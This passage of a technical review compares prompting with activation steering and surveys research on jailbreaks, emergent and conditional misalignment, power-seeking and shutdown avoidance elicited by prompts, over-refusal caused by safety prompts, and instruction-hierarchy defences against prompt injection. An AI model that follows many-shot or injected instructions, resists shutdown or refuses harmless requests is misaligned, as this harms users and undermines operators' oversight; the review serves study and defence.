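Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. The other methods included LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, and sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into many labelled features. (They did not test soft prompts or prefix-tuning.) These are some of the scores for layer 20 of the larger model:

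| Method | What it changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | Hidden states, through a trained adjustment | 0.777 |
| ReFT-r1 | Hidden states, through one trained vector | 0.630 |
| LoRA | The weights | 0.602 |
| Difference in means | Hidden states, through one calculated vector | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states, through one labelled feature | 0.191 |

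Prompting's lead was greater on the larger model. On the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored 0.731 and LoReFT 0.722. Full fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues tried only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts, scored 0.714. The larger model was much better at following a prompt but only slightly easier to change with LoReFT. Fine-tuning had only 72 positive examples per concept, so the results do not show how well it would work with much more data.

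The prompting result held up when *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B, where prompts averaging 93 tokens scored 1.079. The low score for sparse autoencoders understated how well they can steer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled it by choosing features for their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA by using labelled data to select and name the features, but neither result is near prompting's score.

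Other steering methods have caught up. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started by measuring what a prompt does inside the model. They ran the same reply through the model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The prompt changed the states strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas most steering methods add the same vector everywhere. They then trained a replacement:

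$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *z* is a trained vector and α sets the overall strength. The trained function λ(*h*) determines how much of the vector to add at each token. Applied at every layer, this method scored 1.120 on the same AxBench test, slightly above prompting's 1.075. The gap was larger on Gemma-2-2B (0.871 against 0.731), but the replies also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

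*DIAL* trains one small network that reads any instruction and adjusts the model's hidden states to match classifier-free guidance, so it needs no retraining for each new concept. It scored 1.059, compared with 1.049 for prompting in the same experiment, and the two together scored 1.198. Training took about four hours on one high-end processor, and the model ran at 96–99% of its normal speed.

*DIAL* also offers finer control than prompting. As its strength setting increased from 0.5 to 2, the average concept score rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42. Prompting the model to follow the instruction at a given level from 0 to 2 did not provide this control, much as the earlier requests for a percentage of formality had difficulty.

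### Where each method fails

Steering does badly when the target involves specific facts or exact positions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) gives steering an average score of 90.8 on personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. A vector may not supply the details needed to sound like a particular politician. When an instruction required an exact word at an exact position, *DIAL* without a prompt succeeded 10.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 89.5% for prompting.

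Heyman and Vandeputte found a similar limit with formatting. On Gemma-2-9B, their best steering method followed 71.9% of formatting instructions, while prompting followed 85.7%. Steering did worse partly because a single vector for "use several sections" does not encode how many sections the user wants. Adding a single-layer version of their method to the prompt raised the result to 93.1%. On Mistral-7B, the same combination raised it from 61.8% to 85.5% but made the text less coherent.

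Prompting can work less well than steering when the target is a general tendency. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, calculate a steering vector and remove the parts it shares with other concepts, such as topic or writing style. On all three models they tested, their method did worse than prompting on AxBench but better for emotion, personality and truthfulness. On Gemma-2-9B, a prompt asking for truthfulness lowered the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 79.5 to 71.9, while steering raised it to 92.2. The comparison favours steering somewhat, because Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering settings for each concept but used only a short instruction as the prompt.

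Prompts also become less effective in long conversations. Xenos and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a concept in its system prompt and continued the conversation for 20 turns. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 91% to 71%. With their steering method, which acts on every token, the share fell less, from 93% to 80%, but with a standard steering vector it fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself.

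The decline was much steeper when *DIAL* mentioned the concept only in the first user message and then asked nine further questions. On the 0–2 scale, prompting's concept score dropped from 1.44 in the first turn to 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth, close to the 0.16 of a model with no steering. The score for *DIAL*'s own method fell from 1.55 to 0.69. The sudden drop after one turn suggests that the model may have treated the instruction as part of the first question. Xenos and colleagues used a system prompt and follow-up questions that depended on earlier replies, and both probably helped to keep the model expressing the concept.

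Repeating the instruction in every user message largely solved the problem. Prompting's concept score in the tenth turn was 1.27, and its overall score was 1.34 instead of 0.25. An operator can add such a reminder automatically, using a few extra tokens per turn and without access to the model's internals. Prompting and *DIAL* together had a higher overall score of 1.47.

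## Experiments on whether prompts weaken safety training

Researchers have tested whether prompts can overcome safety training by using direct instructions, long series of unsafe examples, very long contexts and cues from a model's own training data.

### Opposite instructions to the same model

Hoscilowicz tested six Qwen3 models with two prompt endings, one encouraging power-seeking behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown, and the other forbidding it. The table gives the share of replies that showed such behaviour, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. "Thinking" models have extra training in long reasoning.

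| Model | Encouraging text | Restraining text | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 |
| 4B instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 |
| 4B thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 |
| 30B base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 |
| 30B instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 |
| 30B thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 |

Post-training made the models respond more strongly to both texts. The 30B instruct model refused only 13% of the prompts with the encouraging text. It refused 20% with the restraining text, so most of its acceptable replies in that case carried out the task without seeking power. Its safety training evidently did not stop it from following a short instruction to preserve its ability to act.

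Hoscilowicz compared only these two texts and did not test the model without either, so the results do not show how much the encouraging text changed the model's usual behaviour. He also warns against reading much into differences of a few points.

### The power law for unsafe demonstrations

An attacker can also use examples instead of instructions. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with up to hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving in ways that safety training discourages. These prompts worked on the most widely used commercial models of the time.

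To measure the effect, the researchers used the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an unsafe answer, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has an NLL of 6.9, one with a probability of 50% has an NLL of 0.69, and a certain answer has an NLL of 0. As the number of demonstrations *n* grew, the NLL fell roughly according to a power law:

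$$L(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is the NLL after one demonstration, and α determines how quickly the NLL falls as *n* grows. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the NLL by $2^{-\alpha}$. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves the NLL. On logarithmic axes, the graph of NLL against *n* is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ and a height set by *C*.

The simplest Bayesian account predicts a different curve. In the earlier example, the prior odds of an unwanted persona were 1 to 1,000, and each demonstration doubled them. The next table compares that persona's probability, used here as the probability of an unsafe answer, with a power law that starts from the same point. The power law uses invented values of 6.2 for *C* and 0.5 for α.

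| Demonstrations | Simple Bayesian prediction | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 98.5% | 21% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 46% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 68% |

Under the Bayesian model, the probability jumps abruptly somewhere between 4 and 16 demonstrations, whereas under the power law it starts rising sooner but climbs slowly. The slow climb gives developers much more warning than an abrupt jump would, because tests with a few dozen demonstrations can help predict the effect of several hundred.

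A more realistic Bayesian model can also produce a slow rise. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) points out that similar demonstrations are partly redundant, so each adds less evidence than an independent one would. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personas likewise gave each new example less weight than the one before.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a Bayesian law with a separate term for how efficiently a model learns from examples. On GPT-2 models, it was as accurate as existing scaling laws. They also suppressed a behaviour with fine-tuning or preference training, then tried to restore it with demonstrations. The law accurately predicted when the behaviour would return, in these controlled experiments and in larger models trained to follow instructions.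 The power law is therefore weak evidence against the idea that prompts select among behaviours already in the weights.

Harmless tasks often follow the same kind of law, according to Schaeffer, who co-wrote *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. This makes the problem hard to fix, because preventing a model from learning from its prompt would also remove much of what makes prompts useful.

### What the fixes achieve and what they cost

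Safety training could make a many-shot attack harder by raising *C* or lowering α. With the invented values above, an unsafe answer reaches a probability of 50% after 80 demonstrations. Doubling *C* raises the number of demonstrations needed to 320, while halving α raises it to about 6,400.

Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised *C* but left α unchanged, so an attacker with enough room in the context window could still succeed. Modifying the incoming prompt worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

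Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, managed to flatten the slope as well. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and combined two defences:

- Input sanitisation removes the chat template's real role markers from the user's text, so that an invented conversation looks less like the model's own earlier replies.
- Fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples taught the model to give a proper reply after a series of bad ones. The examples also included ordinary conversations and a harmless pattern-learning task, to preserve the model's other abilities.

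They tested the model on three sets of harmful questions and on a task where the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting the user. Given as many demonstrations as would reliably fit, usually 48, the original model replied appropriately to 55–79% of the harmful questions, depending on the set, and to only about 4% of the prompts in the insult task. Sanitisation alone raised these figures to at least 99% for the harmful questions and about 37% for the insult task. Fine-tuning alone raised every figure to at least 96%.

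With both defences, the NLL of unsafe answers stopped falling on three of the four tests but still fell slowly on the fourth. For the fine-tuned model, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks on the fourth test would begin to succeed at about 256 demonstrations, which would need a context window four times as long as the model's. They think that including sanitised attacks in their training data explains why they succeeded where Anil and colleagues had not. But they suspect that sanitisation worked partly because a small model has trouble reading unfamiliar role markers, in which case it would help a larger model less.

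The fixes had few measurable drawbacks. The fine-tuned model learned from harmless examples as well as before, did not score significantly worse on a test of conversation, and refused fewer harmless requests. But when two other models compared ordinary chat replies, they chose the original model's by more than two to one. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

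They rejected another method that flattened the slope even more effectively. It trained the model to predict the bad replies in the demonstrations as well as the good reply at the end, and they judged the risk of teaching it the bad behaviour too great. They also tried activation steering, which either had no effect or disrupted ordinary use of the prompt. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a defence that adds one fixed safe example to the prompt and needs no training.

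### Long contexts and refusal

Many-shot prompts are both long and full of bad examples. To study the effect of length, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to the prompts of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The padding consisted of random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. The researchers gave the agents harmful tasks, such as spreading disinformation, and harmless counterparts. They used only the easiest versions, which came with step-by-step instructions, so that failures would mostly be due to the padding rather than the difficulty of the task.

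With 200,000 random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano refused about 40% of harmful tasks, up from about 5%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate instead fell sharply from about 80%. In the paper's abstract, the rate falls to about 10%, but in the main text it halves. GPT-5 had a very high refusal rate that did not fall with more padding, but the researchers tested it less because of the cost.

Long contexts also made some agents much less competent. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. An agent that stops refusing does little harm if it can no longer use its tools. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that some of the additional refusals may not have come from safety training. They also found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had begun the task, when it might already have done something harmful.

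Performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task instead of after it, perhaps because the instructions were then closer to where the agent began its work. Length alone therefore does not consistently weaken refusals, but refusal rates measured on short prompts poorly predict an agent's behaviour in long ones.

### Bad examples that affect unrelated answers

In a many-shot jailbreak, the new request usually resembles the demonstrations. Emergent misalignment is broader because narrow bad examples lead a model to behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first observed it after fine-tuning. In *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* (2026), Afonin and colleagues produced it with examples in the prompt alone. They explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

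Their explanation leaves open what a model treats as context to follow. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, point out that earlier prompts both exposed the model to harmful text and invited it to continue that text. To separate the two, they presented sets of eight answers containing reckless advice on finance or extreme sports both as demonstrations of an assistant's replies and as documents to consult, keeping the wording and order the same. The model then answered 64 other questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored its replies.

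Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned replies 30.6% of the time after financial demonstrations and 0.6% of the time after the same text in documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. In one case, a user felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, the model advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home, whereas after the documents it suggested learning some of the language and building a community.

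The difference appeared in all ten sets of answers for each subject. It was about as large when Liu and colleagues kept only the 35 questions least related to money, danger, health and crime. Human raters who did not know how the model had received the text found similar rates.

In a further test on one set of financial answers, they changed the presentation step by step.

| Presentation of the same harmful answers | Misaligned replies |
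|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The log, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The prompt therefore had to contain bad behaviour and present it as something to carry on. A question-and-answer layout was not enough to cause the effect. The request to continue was not enough either, because the rate stayed at 0% when the text contained safe advice of the same length. Some of this may be ordinary instruction-following, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that obeys a request to copy reckless advice will give reckless advice. That explanation is less complete for the plain demonstrations, which contained no explicit request.

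The source of the text affected some models' behaviour. Liu and colleagues placed financial advice either in the assistant's earlier replies or in the output of a tool, and asked the model to continue in the same way. Gemini's rate was 52% when the advice was in its earlier replies and 45% when it was in tool output. Grok 4.1's rate fell from 35% to 1%, so it largely ignored the request when the advice came from a tool. Post-training can apparently teach a model to treat identical words differently depending on their role.

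Most other models were less susceptible. With plain demonstrations, Grok 4.1 had a gap of 11 to 13 points and Kimi K2.5 had a weak one. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 had none, but each condition included only 32 replies. If 9% of a model's replies were misaligned, a sample of 32 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. Several open Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent gap, even with 128 demonstrations.

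More demonstrations did not make the effect stronger in Gemini. With financial advice, the rate was about 40% for two to eight demonstrations but fell to 8% for 64, as refusals became more common. This differs from the power law, but the result comes from a single set of examples and was measured on unrelated questions, whereas the power law describes answers of the same kind as the demonstrations. A newer model may detect the danger more easily in a longer series of reckless answers.

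A search system can give a model harmful text without an attacker writing to the model directly. Liu and colleagues had Gemini answer questions about finance and sports using retrieved documents, some of them harmful. 1.0% of its finance answers and 2.6% of its sports answers were unsafe. When the prompt asked it to follow the behaviour in the documents, these rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. The effect on unrelated questions was weaker, and for finance it was not statistically significant.

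Liu and colleagues found that an operator's system prompt stopped the attacks they tested. They kept the user's message identical and added a system message saying that the harmful block was untrusted evidence. The rate of misaligned replies fell from 40–56% to zero in all four comparisons, with 105 replies in each. In a separate check of similar system messages, the model could still find a code hidden in the untrusted block every time, so it had not ignored the text. They did not test attacks that adapt to the defence. The system message also described the text as evidence and carried more authority than the user's message, so the experiment does not separate these two effects.

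### Cues that bring back trained behaviour

A prompt can also reveal a problem that earlier training put into the weights. In the original work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Developers can suppress such behaviour in several ways, and standard tests suggest that these methods work.

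Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated those tests with small reminders of the bad training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

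Training GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests. A system prompt that asked for answers as Python strings raised this to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under the same prompt was still 22%.

Further training on good examples worked better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o's rate under the coding prompt was 0.41%, which is low but still about ten times the rate without that prompt. A developer who tested only with the standard questions could easily miss the remaining problem.

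Dubiński and colleagues also studied inoculation prompting, which uses a prompt during training to limit what the model learns from bad data. For example, if some training answers are deliberately false, a developer can add a system prompt with an instruction to give false answers. The model can then fit the data by learning to follow that instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to become dishonest in general. The developer removes the prompt after training.

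One experiment tested inoculation prompting on a data set of 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 trained on this data without inoculation called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the special format of those 90 answers. When the training data included a system prompt about playing an unexpected character, seven of ten models did so no more than 1% of the time. Using the same prompt again after training raised the rate to nearly 100%.

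Other prompts could also bring the persona back, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters but shared words with the inoculation prompt. The results varied widely. One prompt had no effect on some of the models but brought out the persona 90% of the time in others. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording restored the persona.

These results seem to conflict with experience at Anthropic, which has begun to use inoculation prompting when training Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in the company's reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues suggested several reasons for the difference and tested two of them on a data set of deliberately wrong trivia answers.

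In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own outputs. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers instead of another model's, its misalignment fell from 21.6% to 11.6% under the inoculation prompt and disappeared under other prompts. The same change did not reliably reduce misalignment in Qwen3-32B. Anthropic's models also reason before they answer. DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate fell from 18.4% to 6.3% when it trained on answers that another model had written after reasoning, and to 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning too. Anthropic also evaluated its models without the inoculation prompt, so it would not have detected misalignment that returns only under that prompt.

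All these experiments began with fine-tuning on bad data, usually on a small scale. In the insecure-code experiment, harmless system prompts that triggered misalignment in inoculated models had no such effect on the original model. The prompts therefore revealed a fault that training had left in the weights, rather than weakening sound safety training. Testers who do not know what was in the training data are unlikely to guess which prompts will reveal such a fault. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a related problem in a more realistic setting. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agents.

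### Safety side effects of harmless steering

A developer may also weaken a model's refusals while trying to make it more useful. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Externalities*, using activation steering on three older open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. One steering vector made the models more willing to answer harmless requests, and another made them write in JSON, a structured data format. With the first vector, Gemma refused 1% of harmless requests instead of 18%.

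Both vectors also led to more harmful answers to a set of 400 harmful requests. The compliance vector raised Llama-3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2's from 0% to 11.5%. Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated method's success rate against Llama-2 rose from 77% without steering to 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector.

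The compliance result is not very surprising, because the researchers made that vector by reversing one for refusal. The JSON result is more worrying, since a data format has no obvious connection with safety. Steering changed the models' predictions most at the first few tokens of a reply. Refusals usually begin there with an apology, which is missing when the reply starts as structured data.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering can also make a model safer. The study tested vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually less than 15 points. A vector that strongly reduced jailbreaks also made Qwen models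 refuse many more harmless requests.

In five of the six models, the overlap between a steering vector and the refusal direction predicted most of the differences between traits in their effect on jailbreaks. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made jailbreaks easier. But removing the overlapping part typically reduced the effect by only 15–25%. This may be because other directions also affect refusal, or because later layers restore the removed part.

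How much of this applies to prompts is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues calculated the JSON vector by comparing hidden states with and without a written request for JSON, so the request moves the model's hidden states in that direction, at least at the end of the prompt. An ordinary formatting instruction could therefore plausibly have a similar side effect. But a steered model may not behave like a prompted one, and their main experiments did not test whether a written request for JSON makes harmful answers more likely. A developer can easily check this by sending the same harmful requests with and without the formatting instruction and comparing the refusal rates.

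## Experiments on using prompts to protect safety

An operator can also use the prompt as a defence, most simply by telling the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers can train a model to give the operator's instructions more weight than other people's, and a provider can limit which parts of the sequence its customers may write.

### Safety instructions and examples of refusal

A safety system prompt is a standing instruction to avoid harm. An in-context defence adds demonstrations, usually of an assistant refusing a few harmful requests, and so works like a many-shot jailbreak in reverse. Both need only text access. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, tested four protective prompts on four open models from 2023 and 2024:

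- Llama 2's default system prompt asks for safe and responsible answers.
- Goal prioritisation states a safety policy and adds two demonstrations, one of a helpful answer to a harmless request and one of a refusal.
- Intention analysis has the model work out what the user wants in one turn and answer in the next.
- SAGE has the model judge whether a request is safe before answering it.

These are the results for Mistral-7B. The attack was adversarial text found by an optimisation program, and the exam was multiple-choice with four options.

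| Prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Attack success | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 9% | 78% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 system prompt | 90% | 23% | 10% | 52.1% |
| Goal prioritisation | 99% | 38% | 1% | 32.8% |
| Intention analysis | 99% | 36% | 1% | 30.1% |
| SAGE | 100% | 100% | 2% | 26.1% |

All four prompts made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The harmless requests in the test were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the model would refuse harmless requests less often in everyday use. SAGE's 100% refusal rate is probably misleading. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could also appear in a safety comment before a helpful answer. SAGE also raised the model's score in ordinary conversation, which would be odd if the model refused everything.

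A safety prompt can do more harm than good if the model is already cautious. Llama-2-7B refused 98.5% of harmful requests without any added prompt. Its default system prompt raised this to 100%, but also raised needless refusals from 40% to 91%. On Llama-3.1-70B, the same prompt raised refusals of harmful requests from 88% to 97.5% and lowered exam accuracy from 63.8% to 55.7%. Goal prioritisation cut that model's exam accuracy to 22.2%, which is worse than guessing, yet improved its score in open-ended conversation. The added text may therefore have interfered with answering in the exam's format more than it damaged the model's knowledge.

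Si and colleagues prepared the attacks in advance, so these results don't show how well the prompts would work against an attacker who adapts to them. Protection varied even among the prepared attacks, and Llama 2's system prompt reduced the success rate of a second automated attack on Mistral-7B only from 76% to 61%.

### More refusals without better judgement

A higher refusal rate can mean that a model has become better at recognising harmful requests, or just that it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study eyewitnesses, among other things. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. Then

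$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d'* means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily. If a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, its *d'* is 2 and its *c* is 0. If a new system prompt raises these rates to 93% and 31%, the model refuses more harmful requests, but *d'* is still about 2 and only *c* changes, falling to −0.5.

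Real system prompts had a similar effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, such as prompts that emphasise answering, refusing or asking for clarification. On average, *c* was 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering and 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusing, and it was higher with the answering prompts in every model. At a typical *d'* of 2.4, switching from answering prompts to refusing prompts would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. The kind of prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on *d'*.

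More detailed instructions didn't improve judgement either. Stating exact conditions for refusal, and then adding a default for uncertain cases, made models refuse more readily but did not significantly change *d'*. Differences between models were far larger, so an operator who needs better judgement will probably gain more by switching models than by rewriting the prompt.

The analysis treats all replies other than refusals as the same, including offers of safe help. Prompts that asked for safe alternatives raised the share of replies offering them from 2.8% to 6.8%, and prompts that asked for clarification raised the share of clarifying replies from 32% to 47%. The labels came from a small language model, which agreed with a human rater on only 69% of the 105 replies they both labelled. The three leading commercial models each replied to only 28 to 30 different requests in the refusal analysis,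 so the results are weak evidence about them.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

A safety prompt is of little use if the user can override it. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models often gave an operator's text no more authority than text from users or strangers. This left the models open to jailbreaks and to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model is only supposed to process, such as an email. To address this, they trained the model to give priority to the system message, then the user, then text from tools.

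Ignoring all lower-ranking instructions would make a model useless. If the system message sets up a car sales assistant and the user asks for Spanish, the assistant should switch to Spanish. If the user tells it to become a gardening adviser, it should not. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule in terms of sets. Let $B_0$ be all possible replies and $C_i$ the replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting down from the highest rank. Then

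$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, the system message might require JSON and the user might ask for Spanish. A reply can satisfy both, so the model should write JSON in Spanish. If a web page then includes an instruction to write plain prose, no reply can satisfy all three, and the model should ignore that instruction.

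Wallace and colleagues made training examples for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. Their model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they used a language model to write a system rule, such as never giving legal advice, and user messages designed to get around it. They trained their model to answer as it would have without the user's instruction, or to refuse if that left nothing to do.

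Tasks such as translation needed a different method, because an instruction inside the text is part of what the model should translate. The researchers added a system message telling the model to treat such instructions as data. They kept the answers that followed this message and trained the model on them without the message, which moved the prompt's effect into the weights. They also trained the model to ignore every instruction it found on a web page, which is safer but rules out some legitimate uses.

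They applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. A system message that only explained the ranking was much less effective. However, the trained model refused harmless questions about its system message more often, as well as harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

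### When the system message and the user disagree

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models followed such a ranking. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task, then swapped them, which gave 1,200 test cases. They also rewrote these cases in longer, more realistic language. A program checked which rule each reply had followed.

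| Model | Followed a single rule on its own | Followed the system message in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 45.8% |

(The first column covers the short versions of the tasks, and the second averages both versions and three ways of writing the system message.)

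A model that ignored which message had priority and always followed the rule it preferred would obey the system message half the time, because each rule appeared there in half the cases. Scores near 10% therefore suggest that some models gave more weight to the user's message. The models also preferred some rules to others, with all six favouring lower-case text over capitals, for example.

The two GPT models did best, which Geng and colleagues attribute to instruction-hierarchy training. When the system message simply stated its rule, GPT-4o pointed out the conflict with the user's rule in only 12% of its replies, but in those replies it almost never followed the user's rule. Labelling the two rules and stating which should take priority helped a great deal, raising Claude's score from 20% to 77%. But this statement worked about as well in the user's message as in the system message, so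 the models seem to have responded more to what it said than to which message it was in.

The test is harsh in some ways. It concerns formatting, not safety, and a reasonable assistant might think users should decide how long their own blog posts are. The models also date from 2024.

### Tests and training in 2026

Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, the user asked the model to break a rule in the system message. In others, the user set a harmless task, and text returned by a tool, such as a support ticket, contained a conflicting instruction. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction.

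| Model | System against user | User against tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Open-weight models averaged 55.5% on tool conflicts, compared with 79.3% for closed models, although Gemma 4, an open model, did well. Models also resisted some kinds of instruction more than others. They resisted unauthorised instructions to close other people's support tickets 94% of the time, but instructions about the format of the reply only about half the time. This is better than the reverse, but it means that a test of formatting alone may understate how well a model resists instructions to take dangerous actions.

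The wording of the system prompt made a large difference for some models. Adding clauses that told the model to reject attempts to override a rule raised average compliance with the system message from 78.3% to 93.2%. For tool conflicts, a detailed warning about hidden instructions raised Grok 4.20's score from 31.0% to 88.9% but left Qwen3 235B's at about 5%. A safety prompt therefore seems to work only if the model already gives such warnings some weight. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), system rules about visual content were the hardest for almost every model.

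Two or three ranks may also be too few for an AI agent that takes instructions from several people, files and other agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 853 tasks, tagging instructions within a single message with up to 12 levels of priority. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed only 42.7% of the tasks correctly. One mistake failed the whole task, so a model that followed each of six independent rules 87% of the time would pass only 43% of such tasks. But accuracy also fell when the researchers added levels and kept the number of rules the same. In a version where larger numbers meant higher priority, slightly changing the numbers without changing their order altered the pass or fail result in at least 8% of tasks for five of six models.

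*IH-Challenge* describes a newer approach to training. Its tasks are easy apart from the conflict between instructions, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, and a short program can grade each one. During training, a second model writes the lower-ranking message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it to make it harder to resist.

Guo and colleagues used this method on GPT-5 Mini. Across 16 tests, the model followed the higher-ranking instruction 94.1% of the time on average, up from 84.1%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model was no less helpful. It became more responsive to the operator's policy and less responsive to users who tried to get around it, which is the best evidence here that authorised and unauthorised steerability can move in opposite directions.

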